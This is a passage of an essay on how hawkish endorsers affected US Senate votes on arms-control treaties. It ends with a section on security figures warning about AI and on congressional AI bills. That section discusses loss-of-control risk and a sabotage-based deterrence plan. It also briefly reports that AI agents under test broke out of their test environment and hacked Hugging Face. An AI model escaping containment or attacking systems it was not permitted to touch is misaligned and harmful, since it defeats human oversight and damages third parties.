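|---|---|---|
| Dove | 40% | 45% |
| Hawk | 47% | 60% |

Here the hawk scores 15 points higher than the dove when both make the security argument, but only 7 points higher when both make the moral one. The security argument scores higher than the moral one by 13 points when the hawk makes it and by 5 when the dove does. Someone who compared only the dove's moral appeal with the hawk's security appeal would see a 20-point difference and could attribute it to either the messenger or the message. Political campaigns usually offer only that comparison, because hawks and doves tend to choose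 different arguments.

The difference between 13 and 5 is the most interesting number, because it would show that the argument works better when a hawk makes it, but it is also the hardest to measure. By the formula used for the Arctic experiment, researchers would need about 6,100 people to estimate it to within 5 points, five times as many as Mattes and Weeks had.

Even this design would not separate the two effects perfectly. People may assume that someone who makes a security argument is a hawk, and that anything a general supports is safe. Golby and colleagues examined what respondents inferred from the officers' views, and concluded that these views changed opinion mainly by affecting how legitimate the mission seemed and, to a lesser degree, whether people expected it to succeed.

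Trager and Vavreck's experiments show that a president's wording can matter when the speaker stays the same. A president who backed down after a specific threat lost more approval than one who backed down after a vague threat. But the wording changed what the president had committed to, not his reasons, so we can't infer from them whether a security argument would persuade more people than a moral one.

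Security arguments for agreements can also backfire, because convincing people that a rival is dangerous enough to be worth restraining may remind them why they don't trust it. Nunn could avoid this problem in 1991 because he was asking for money to destroy Soviet weapons, with Americans watching. It is harder to avoid when an agreement asks the United States to limit itself. Early results from research on trade suggest that people easily start to think in terms of security. Merely mentioning the economic harms of trade could lead Americans to see it as a security matter, even when the partner was Canada. These results don't establish whether people then become more willing to cooperate.

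### Critics, details and time

The people who judged President Richards did not hear from a hawkish critic like Henry Jackson, who fought SALT II while Nunn bargained over it. If hawks speak on both sides, their credentials may partly cancel out. Golby and colleagues found that military opposition had a larger effect than military support, which suggests that the hawk opposing an agreement might even have the advantage. Jost and Kertzer did include disagreement between advisers, but it is easier for a respondent to choose between a general and a civilian than for a senator to choose between two hawks.

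The effects may also shrink as people learn more. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Ryan Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated a range of survey experiments, varying how much information the scenarios gave. Making the situation hypothetical did not change the results much, so the fictional President Richards is probably not a serious problem. But adding context weakened the effects, and a treaty fight gives people a lot of context, from missile counts to the latest crisis.

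Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, argue that most survey experiments cover a single issue, so they don't show how much the effect of leaders' messages varies between issues. Results about troops in the Arctic or a raid on terrorists might therefore be a poor guide to warhead limits and an even poorer one to agreements on AI.

Experiments like the Arctic one also measure opinion in a single survey. Mattes and Weeks asked about Richards twice, before and after China's response, but the questions can only have been minutes apart. The Senate can take months to consider a treaty, so an endorsement that persuades people on the day they hear it might no longer affect their opinion by the time senators vote.

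### From respondents to senators

In an experiment everyone hears the message, but most Americans had heard little or nothing about New START. Suppose a hawk's endorsement moved people by 10 points but reached only the 17 percent who had heard more than a little about the treaty. National opinion would change by less than 2 points, which few senators would notice.

We have some reason to expect that a hawk's support would influence legislators directly, as well as the public. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the general public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two groups' decisions differ.

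But this similarity doesn't mean that all legislators would react alike. In an experiment, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) tested how credible decision-makers from the Israeli parliament found signals such as public threats and military preparations. The decision-makers' judgments depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. If American senators are similar, the same endorsement might reassure a moderate and leave a committed hawk unmoved.

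Senators also talk to each other before they decide. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found that groups at first judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. The experiment used small groups, not Senate committees, but the result gives supporters of an agreement a reason to reach senators before they settle on a view of the rival as a group.

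A senator who does want to follow public opinion may misread it. Kertzer, Joshua Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought Americans were more isolationist than they were. In a related experiment, elites also underestimated how much an international organization's endorsement would sway the public. So a hawk could persuade many voters to support an agreement without their senators realizing it.

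## Why did Republican support fall, and how much had the messengers mattered?

Hawks' endorsements do not seem to have reliably moved senators after the Cold War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed every major arms control treaty that reached a vote, yet Republican support fell from 91 percent for START II in 1996 to 7 percent for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, rose to 100 percent for George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, and dropped to a third for New START.

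Republican support collapsed for treaties that Democratic presidents had signed, rather than declining steadily. The test ban is the most extreme case.

### A vote the treaty's supporters had asked for

Bill Clinton signed the test ban in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to consider it until Clinton submitted unrelated agreements on missile defense and climate change. The impasse lasted almost two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked Helms for hearings. When he turned them down, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's other business.

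Meanwhile Jon Kyl and James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary, spent August and September quietly lobbying uncommitted Republicans. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* reports that Kyl later said 34 senators had agreed by September 14 to vote no, just enough to block a treaty. The Democrats did not know this when Trent Lott, the majority leader, suddenly offered them a vote. They negotiated for a little more time and accepted on October 1. Joseph Biden said that if the treaty was going to die, the world should at least know who had killed it.

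The terms allowed 18 hours of debate on the test ban and one amendment from each party's leader. The treaty got three days of hearings, only one before the Foreign Relations Committee, while the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor in 1988. Clinton then began a public campaign for the test ban, but within days both parties' leaders could see he would lose.

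Sixty-two senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter on October 12 favoring a delay. Lott would agree only if Clinton asked for one and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked but would not promise. Lott and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, then reached a tentative deal to put the treaty off until 2001 unless there were "extraordinary circumstances." Changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and a small group that included Helms, Kyl and James Inhofe refused.

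The Democrats had one more chance, a procedural vote on whether to take up the treaty. They needed only a simple majority. Lott treated the vote as a test of party loyalty and won 55–45. Every Republican voted with him, including those who had just asked for a delay and the four who went on to support the treaty. The Senate then rejected the treaty 51–48, with Robert Byrd voting "present."

Clinton called the vote "partisan politics of the worst kind." In *The Real Story*, Kyl (1999) replied that people were looking too hard for hidden motives and that senators had simply rejected a bad treaty. The State Department's International Information Programs described a mix of partisanship and conviction, which seems right. We can't separate the two motives using the final vote alone, but the procedural vote helps. The 24 Republicans who wanted a delay could have had one by voting for it, but none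 did. Party discipline clearly changed those votes, whatever the senators thought of the treaty.

### Hawks against hawks

The treaty had many supporters with defense credentials. William Cohen, a former Republican senator and Clinton's defense secretary, testified for it. So did General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and his predecessor, General John Shalikashvili. In the International Information Programs' *Gore Statement on US Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty* (1999), Al Gore noted that former chairmen from the Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations had endorsed it. Paul Nitze, a Reagan negotiator and a hawk by most definitions, wrote a letter to the Washington Post, quoted by International Information Programs, urging the Senate to approve it.

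Against them stood six former defense secretaries, all of whom had held that post under Republican presidents: Schlesinger, Melvin Laird, Donald Rumsfeld, Caspar Weinberger, Frank Carlucci and Dick Cheney. Their letter, printed in the Washington Times' *Former Defense Chiefs Oppose Pact* (1999), made several arguments:

- Weapons age, and without explosive tests nobody could be sure that repairs and replacement parts worked.
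- In time, nobody in the laboratories would have designed or tested a weapon, and the country would go through "an extended unlearning curve."
- Other states could hide small tests, partly by setting them off in large underground caverns, which could dampen the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70.
- Allies who doubted American weapons might build their own.

They compared an untested warhead with the Navy's torpedoes at the start of the Second World War, which often passed under their targets or failed to explode because the Navy had not tested them enough.

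The treaty's supporters had a good answer to concerns about aging weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, specialists found about 830 defects in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993, most of them by taking weapons apart and inspecting them, and less than 1 percent through nuclear tests. This weakens the claim that tests are needed to find problems, but it doesn't fully answer the secretaries, who worried more about whether a repair would work.

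The directors of the three weapons laboratories took a position between the two sides. They told the Armed Services Committee that the country was heading into "uncharted waters" and that the $4.5 billion-a-year program to maintain weapons without testing might not succeed. When Carl Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the program and adopted Clinton's six safeguards. They confirmed this in writing the next day, but opponents already had the testimony they needed.

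Clinton's safeguards resembled those Kennedy gave the Joint Chiefs in 1963, except that Clinton had to offer computer simulations and experiments instead of underground tests. He also promised to consider leaving the treaty if officials could no longer certify an important weapon. But this treaty was much more restrictive than Kennedy's, because it was permanent and banned even the smallest nuclear explosions.

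Because there were hawks on both sides, senators could choose which ones to believe. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, quoted the secretaries' letter in a *Senate Floor Speech* and described the secretaries as members of both parties, which made them sound more independent than they were. If senators, like the public in Golby and colleagues' experiments, give more weight to military opposition than to military support, six skeptical defense secretaries could outweigh a larger number of supportive generals.

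The votes of the original Observer Group also give little reason to hope that expertise will produce agreement. Four of its Republicans, Richard Lugar, Ted Stevens, John Warner and Don Nickles, were still in the Senate in 1999, and all four voted against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. They had all supported the INF Treaty, but years of following arms talks had not made them dependable votes for later agreements.

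### Lugar in 1997, 1999 and 2012

Two years earlier, the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons worldwide. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations negotiated it and Bush signed it, but Clinton had to win the Senate's consent. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower 2008) compares it with the test ban because so much else was the same, including the president, the Republican majority and Helms's opposition.

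Clinton's first attempt to get the treaty through the Senate failed. In September 1996 Bob Dole, who was running against him for president, wrote to Lott with reservations about it. Moderate Republicans began to back away, and the administration had the vote called off. In April 1997, with the election over, Dole and Lott both came out in favor, and the Senate approved the treaty 74–26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it.

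The treaty was the same and a prominent Republican had changed his mind, which suggests a messenger effect, but Clinton had also campaigned much harder the second time, made concessions to Helms, and gained active help from the chemical industry. Bower thinks the president's leadership mattered most, but also calls Lugar arguably the most pivotal individual because of his quiet work on undecided senators. Lugar had supported the treaty both times, though, so his support alone can't explain why the second attempt succeeded.

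On October 7, 1999, Lugar announced that he would vote against the test ban. In *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (Lugar 1999), he regretted the "abrupt and truncated" process but also objected to the treaty itself. International Information Programs reported that he thought it was not of the same caliber as earlier treaties and had a "practically nonexistent enforcement process."

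Lugar's refusal to support the treaty doesn't seem to have caused its defeat. By Kyl's count, opponents had enough votes three weeks before he spoke, although Bower believes that the refusal of Republicans like Lugar gave them crucial momentum. Lugar may have made the defeat larger, and he certainly made it harder to dismiss as the work of extremists.

Lugar lost his seat in 2012, when Richard Mourdock, Indiana's state treasurer, beat him by about 20 points in the May Republican primary. In a statement that night, Lugar listed recent votes he had known would be unpopular with some Republicans, including those on New START, the bank bailout, aid to the auto industry and the confirmation of two of Obama's Supreme Court nominees. He was also 80 years old, had served for 36 years, and had faced months of questions about whether he still lived in Indiana.

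Lugar's defeat shows that a career's work on nuclear weapons did not protect a Republican from his own party's voters, but not that they punished him for supporting a treaty. Of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START, eight later ran for another term, and only Lugar failed to win renomination. Bob Corker, who had helped Obama get the treaty through the Senate, won his 2012 primary easily. Other senators may still have blamed the treaty for Lugar's defeat, since he was the party's best-known supporter of arms control and his defeat was much more visible than Corker's victory.

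### Leaving without a vote

Presidents need the Senate's consent to join a treaty, but some have left treaties without asking for it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which had more than 30 members, in November 2020. *Restoring Strategic Stability in an Era of Great Power Tension* (Kitfield, 2021) reports that the Trump administration accused Russia of cheating on the INF Treaty and worried about China's missiles, which the treaty did not limit.

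George Shultz, who had helped negotiate the INF Treaty, publicly asked Trump to keep it. Trump withdrew anyway, even though the Senate had approved the treaty 93–5 in 1988. An endorser can help get an agreement approved but has little power over a president who wants to leave it thirty years later.

New START lasted a little longer. Trump's negotiators wanted China to join the talks, and later offered a one-year extension if the United States and Russia froze their entire nuclear arsenals. Russia backed away over how inspectors would check the freeze. Joe Biden agreed to a five-year extension within days of taking office in 2021, which again needed no Senate vote. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. When the treaty expired in February 2026, Trump said he would rather have experts work on a new, modernized treaty than extend the old one.

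### The president's party

In remarks the Arms Control Association published after the 1999 vote, a speaker recalled an old maxim that Republican presidents win two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty much more easily than Democratic presidents do. If the president's party explains Republican support, Republicans should back a Republican president's treaty no matter who else speaks for it, and a Democratic president should struggle even when generals endorse his. If the messengers explain it, enough credible hawks could make up for a Democratic president's disadvantage.

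The president's party mostly explains the record since 1988 better than the messengers do. The three treaties with the lowest Republican support were the test ban (7 percent), New START (33 percent) and the chemical weapons treaty (53 percent), and a Democratic president had to win the votes for all three. The chemical weapons treaty may have done best of these because a Republican president had signed it. START II won more Republican support under Clinton, but Bush had negotiated it, and the Senate voted before Clinton and the Republican majority fought over impeachment.

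The Republican presidents were also known hawks, so their signatures were hawks' endorsements too. As with the paired SALT and later treaties, this makes it hard to separate the effect of a president's party from the effect of his reputation as a hawk. Kennedy, the closest to a hawk among the Democratic presidents, won the votes of 76 percent of Republican senators, but the Senate was much less divided then.

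A small piece of evidence from the House suggests that a sponsor's party can matter even when the sponsor is not a hawk. The advocacy group Council for a Livable World noted in *Key Defense Votes* (2012) that an amendment to cut $1.1 billion from the defense budget passed 247–167 when Mick Mulvaney, a South Carolina Republican, sponsored it with the liberal Democrat Barney Frank. Frank and another Democrat had lost 170–252 with a similar proposal, but the comparison is loose because the failed cut was over seven times as large. Mulvaney was known for wanting to cut spending, not as a hawk. In the same week that his amendment passed, the House voted 235–178 to block money for reducing nuclear forces, so having a Republican sponsor for a budget cut had not made Republicans more willing to accept nuclear cuts.

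### Moscow as a threat

Large majorities of both parties in the Senate approved START I in 1992, START II in 1996 and the Moscow Treaty in 2003. These votes count against Kitfield's argument that the consensus in Washington began to unravel once the Cold War ended. On his view, senators of both parties accepted limits on American weapons because they feared Soviet ones, so support should have dropped soon after 1991, no matter how many hawks continued to endorse treaties.

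Others think that a threatening Moscow makes agreements harder. The Wilson Quarterly's *Au Revoir, Arms Control* summarizes the work of the former diplomat Avis Bohlen, who says the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made it impossible to ratify SALT II. The Stimson Center blames the later decline partly on worsening relations with Russia and partly on partisanship in the United States. Senators may want agreements most when a rival is dangerous but seems willing to bargain, as in 1988. But if either a rise or a fall in the threat can explain a lost vote, the theory doesn't rule out much.

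A better test is whether the two parties moved together, since they face the same rival. In 1979 SALT II lost support among hawks in both parties. But in 1999 and 2010, most Republicans voted no and not one Democrat did. A change in Moscow's behavior can't by itself explain why the parties had come to react so differently.

### Polarization and the missing specialists

Polarization is an obvious possible explanation. The version that Kreps and colleagues describe, in which polarization mainly hurts Democratic presidents, fits better than the simplest version, in which each party opposes the other's president. If the simplest version were right, Democrats should have voted against Bush's Moscow Treaty in large numbers, but none did.

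This version is compatible with the messenger explanation but limits it. A senator who gains enough from the president's defeat will vote no even if an endorser convinces him that the treaty is safe. The 24 Republicans who asked for a delay in 1999 and then voted against a delay are nearly an example.

A related explanation is that the Senate lost the people who understood arms control. Sam Nunn and Cohen both left in January 1997. South Asian Voices' *The United States Must Lead on the CTBT* describes a "new breed" of Republicans in Congress with no love for treaties, and Kitfield says current lawmakers have little memory of the earlier cooperation. If the loss of specialists was the cause, the remaining Republican specialists should have kept supporting treaties while newcomers turned against them, but in 1999 they mostly voted with the newcomers. The explanation fits New START better,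 since Lugar was nearly the only senior Republican who argued for that treaty from the beginning.

### Few people were watching

In December 2010, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, and 31 percent had heard nothing at all, according to the Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite. When voters pay little attention, senators are free to follow either a trusted colleague or their party leader, so low attention doesn't predict how they will vote. It also can't easily explain why Republican votes changed so much, since few voters have ever followed warhead limits closely.

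It does predict that popular treaties will be safer when people notice them. Gore said the test ban had "the overwhelming support of the American people," and Democrats expected voters to punish Republicans for rejecting it. Voters didn't, and other issues decided the 2000 election. In 1997, by contrast, supporters of the chemical weapons treaty commissioned a poll and ran a large publicity campaign. Bower cites an account that many Republican senators openly worried about looking like the party of poison gas. Voters could understand the danger of poison gas without an explanation or a hawk to vouch for it.

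### The Nuclear Freeze

In the early 1980s, the nuclear freeze movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people marched to New York's Central Park in June 1982, and voters approved freeze measures in most of the states that held referendums that year. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn.

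If protest produced the consensus, support for treaties should have risen and fallen with the size of the movement, and politicians should have responded to voters rather than experts. The timing of Reagan's diplomacy fits this fairly well. He opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982 and spoke more warmly about arms control as the 1984 election approached. But he had proposed banning intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the American movement peaked, though after large protests in Europe. He went on to win 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a nuclear freeze.

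The protest movement's timing does not match the Senate's votes well. The movement had faded by the time the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, and there was nothing like it in 1972, 1992, 1996 or 2003, when majorities were just as large. Protest may have helped persuade presidents to negotiate, but that is different from persuading senators to approve the result. It may also have made hawks more useful, because a senator who worried about voters' fear of nuclear war but did not want to side with the protesters could vote for a treaty that Reagan had signed.

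### Did the champions create the consensus or join it?

One way to judge how much the messengers mattered is to count the votes they would have needed to bring to change the outcome. The table shows how many senators would have had to switch from yes to no to defeat each treaty.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Votes needed | Switches that would have defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 80–19 | 66 | 15 |
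| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 88–2 | 60 | 29 |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93–5 | 66 | 28 |
| START I, 1992 | 93–6 | 66 | 28 |
| START II, 1996 | 87–4 | 61 | 27 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 8 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | 95–0 | 64 | 32 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 7 |

For most of these treaties, hawkish endorsers would have had to win over more than a quarter of the Senate to change the outcome. That is hard to believe when so many senators had their own reasons to vote yes. The endorsers could plausibly have decided the vote in 1997 and 2010, and perhaps in 1963, all years when a Democrat was president.

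The numbers support the view that hawkish champions were mostly a result of consensus. Endorsing a treaty is easy when the president belongs to your party and ninety colleagues are about to vote for it. Once the consensus broke, some earlier endorsers became opponents. Laird had backed SALT I under Nixon but opposed the test ban under Clinton, and Warner had supported the INF Treaty but voted with Lott against the test ban. Their positions matched their party's interests often enough to cast some doubt on the idea that their judgment was driving events.

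The best reply is that some hawks took a position before there was a consensus to join. Nunn asked for money to dismantle Soviet weapons when both parties were against it. Lugar supported the chemical weapons treaty while Helms was blocking it, opposed the test ban in 1999, and backed New START in 2010 against most of his party. Someone merely joining the winning side would not have that record. Lugar's opposition to the test ban also made his support for New START more informative, because it showed that he did not approve every treaty.

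Hawks may also have influenced votes that passed by large majorities. Senators watch each other, so a few respected hawks could have turned a close vote into a lopsided one by persuading others that opposition was hopeless. The Joint Chiefs' reversal in 1963 may have had this effect, since Kennedy had feared the treaty would fail without their support.

The clearest case of hawks changing a result may be the defeat of the test ban treaty. In the spring of 1999, many Republicans were undecided on it. By mid-September, after Kyl and Schlesinger had gone to see them, 34 senators were committed to voting no. Those Republicans were probably inclined to listen, and Kyl gave them arguments as well as Schlesinger's famous name. But the votes moved before the hearings, the public campaign or the pressure from Lott, so there are fewer other explanations for this result than for the passage of any of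 the other treaties.

Several opponents said afterward that they still wanted some of what the treaty offered. According to International Information Programs, Warner saw "no technical urgency" to resume testing and proposed a bipartisan commission to find a version of the treaty the Senate could accept. He wanted Schlesinger to lead it.

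## Who warns defense hawks about AI, and who has listened?

Henry Kissinger signed the 2007 appeal for a world without nuclear weapons and a 2023 appeal for AI arms control. Others with security credentials have since warned about AI, including a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, White House advisers from both parties and some Republican legislators. But by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring safeguards for the most advanced AI systems. The measure that seemed closest to passing was a limit on selling AI chips to China, which hawks had other reasons to want.

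Some warnings concern misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Others concern loss of control, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Many officials mostly fear that China will get ahead. Hawks are easily persuaded of that danger, but the usual response is to build AI faster, which doesn't protect against a loss of control that could begin in an American laboratory.

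### Two appeals for talks with China

Kissinger wrote his appeal with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Foreign Affairs published it in October 2023, a month before Kissinger died. The two men thought unrestrained progress in AI could be catastrophic, and they wanted Washington and Beijing to start discussing limits. They looked to nuclear arms control for lessons, although they noted that private companies rather than governments were driving AI's development.

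The next month, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, but we have no evidence that the essay persuaded either of them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, describes the results in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). Diplomats and experts met in Geneva in 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even this agreement took more than a year to negotiate, because China distrusted American proposals for reducing risk and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere.

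Sullivan names an unusually wide range of dangers. Terrorists could use AI to make new biological weapons, military AI could escalate a crisis by mistake, and automated trading could crash the markets. Further ahead, he can imagine a powerful system with aims of its own threatening humanity. He asks for regular senior-level talks with China while the United States tries to keep its lead. He thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control has some merit but gives five reasons why AI is different:

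- Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't count algorithms or easily tell what one can do.
- The same AI model can help with medical research and with weapons, while the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear.
- The threats come from terrorists and from AI systems themselves, as well as from other states.
- In the United States, competing private companies develop AI, so more people have to take part in the talks.
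- Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will progress.

Sullivan achieved more in office than he has by writing. In the 2024 statement, both governments made a commitment, at least on paper, that did not need a vote in Congress. In his essay, he asks a Republican administration to continue a Democratic one's diplomacy, which Republicans would expect a former Democratic official to recommend.

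### Sabotage, chip controls and audits

The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" used much more of the language of hawks. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. Schmidt had also chaired the National Security Commission on AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in almost every intellectual field.

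They argue that a country racing to build such a system might lose control of it, or might succeed and dominate everyone else. Its rivals would be in danger in both cases, so they would have a reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn that into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* describes how it would work:

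1. Each country develops ways to disable a rival's AI project, mainly through cyberattacks on data centers.
2. Governments tell each other in advance what would provoke an attack and how the conflict might escalate.
3. They build data centers far from cities and let rivals monitor them enough to avoid miscalculation.
4. A government tempted to race for superintelligence expects to lose its investment, so it holds back.

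This depends on each side knowing roughly how close the other is. A country that could hide its project would have little reason to hold back, and one that overestimated its rival's progress might attack without cause.

The paper also calls for tighter control of AI chips, more chip manufacturing in the United States and faster adoption of AI by the armed forces. Hendrycks does not want to cut China off from chips completely, because he thinks this might eventually give Beijing a reason to invade Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced ones. But he sees a chance to work with China on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

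Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that national security officials had been fairly receptive because they could easily see that software able to cure cancer might also create plagues. This is his own impression, and officials can be receptive without changing policy. His proposal that chips report their location resembles the Chip Security Act, a bill that had not become law by early December 2026.

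In May 2026 the New York Times published *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* by Dean Ball, who had advised Donald Trump's White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Joe Biden's. They wrote that AI already posed risks to national security and would soon help researchers design more powerful AI. They feared that a "distracted and sclerotic" government would be unable to keep up. According to the AI Law Wiki (2026), they asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

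A joint appeal like this can make an issue politically safer for both parties, as the partnership between Nunn and Lugar may have done in 1991. But neither Ball nor Buchanan had a vote in Congress or a bill to offer. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) attributes the order to the models' cybersecurity risks. This was a step toward what Ball and Buchanan wanted, but they had asked for mandatory audits.

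An agreement with China was not one of their main requests. The NonZero Newsletter, which favors cooperation with Beijing on AI risk, complains that Buchanan and other foreign policy experts of his generation seem uninterested in even discussing it.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, gave a similar warning that month. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he called the release of new AI models "national security events" because the latest systems could find thousands of weaknesses in software that people had thought secure. Republicans can't easily dismiss Mahmood as an opponent of the president. But he presents AI as a matter of American dominance, and a reader who accepts his argument could reasonably conclude that the country should speed up AI development.

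### A former chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs a statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a statement calling for a much stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Fortune (2025) reported that the signers included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

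Mullen is the closest equivalent to the generals who vouched for arms control treaties. He chaired the Joint Chiefs when they endorsed New START in 2010. But he had access then to classified intelligence about Russian forces, and he presumably has nothing comparable about what AI companies are building. Most people with that kind of inside knowledge about AI work for the companies.

We also don't know which danger persuaded Mullen to sign. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes two other signers with security experience, Jon Wolfsthal of Obama's National Security Council and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI. Wolfsthal wrote that developers should not release such a technology until they know it cannot escape human control. The statement does not mention China, so it leaves out what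 a hawk would most likely ask about, how the United States would stop a rival from going ahead.

Other officials share some of these worries. In a survey released in September 2026, dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more (DiMolfetta 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. A few dozen people can't represent the whole department, and its leaders were saying something different. That month Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, called AI a race the United States must not lose. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that a runaway AI would endanger the Pentagon as much as anyone else, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava (*A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*).

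Sam Nunn does not seem to have joined any of these appeals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which he co-founded, has studied a narrower danger, the use of AI in nuclear weapon systems. It published a paper on the subject co-authored by Jill Hruby, who had held a fellowship there in Nunn's name. The paper treats some use of AI as inevitable and recommends managing the risks before the technology matures.

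| Who | Main dangers named | What they ask for | An agreement with China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | Unrestrained AI development | Talks on limits | Yes |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Loss of control, a rival's monopoly, terrorists | Deterrence by sabotage, chip tracking, faster military use | Possibly, on keeping AI from terrorists |
| Mullen, Rice and other signers, 2025 | Loss of control, among others | A prohibition on superintelligence | The statement doesn't mention China |
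| Sullivan, January 2026 | Misuse, accidental war, loss of control | Regular senior-level diplomacy | Talks, while competing for the lead |
| Ball and Buchanan, May 2026 | Immediate security risks, competition with authoritarian states | Export controls, mandatory audits | Not a main request |
| Mahmood, May 2026 | Cyberattacks | A national security strategy for AI | Stresses American dominance |

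### Bills with Republican sponsors

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and three House members, including the Colorado Republican Ken Buck, proposed the earliest and narrowest of the main bills in 2023. It would have barred federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill never got a vote of its own, but in December 2024 Congress used the annual defense law to declare it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved, so Congress was putting existing military practice into law.

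The group most like the old arms control coalition formed in April 2024. Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, joined Jack Reed, the Rhode Island Democrat who then chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Angus King, a Maine independent. They proposed federal oversight of frontier models that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. They turned the plan into a bill that December, but it expired without a vote when that Congress ended weeks later, and Romney retired.

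Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and a hawk on China, has worked on AI rules with Blumenthal since 2023. Their current bill would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision. The bill gained attention after the agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

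Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI that month, and on September 30 he outlined a plan to make companies liable for damage done by agents they design recklessly. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, so a legislator can support strict rules without accepting the most alarming warnings. But Hawley has attacked technology companies for years, so other Republicans can infer little about how dangerous AI is from his support for regulating them. At the same hearing Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican and retired National Guard officer, acknowledged the concerns but emphasized AI's uses.

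| Measure | Main sponsors | What it would do | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch bill, 2023 | Markey (D), Lieu (D), Beyer (D), Buck (R) | Require human control of nuclear launches | No separate vote, but a policy statement became law |
| Framework on extreme risks, 2024 | Romney (R), Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R), King (I) | Oversee models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks | Became a bill, which expired |
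| Federal AI evaluation program, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Assess and monitor AI systems | Not passed |
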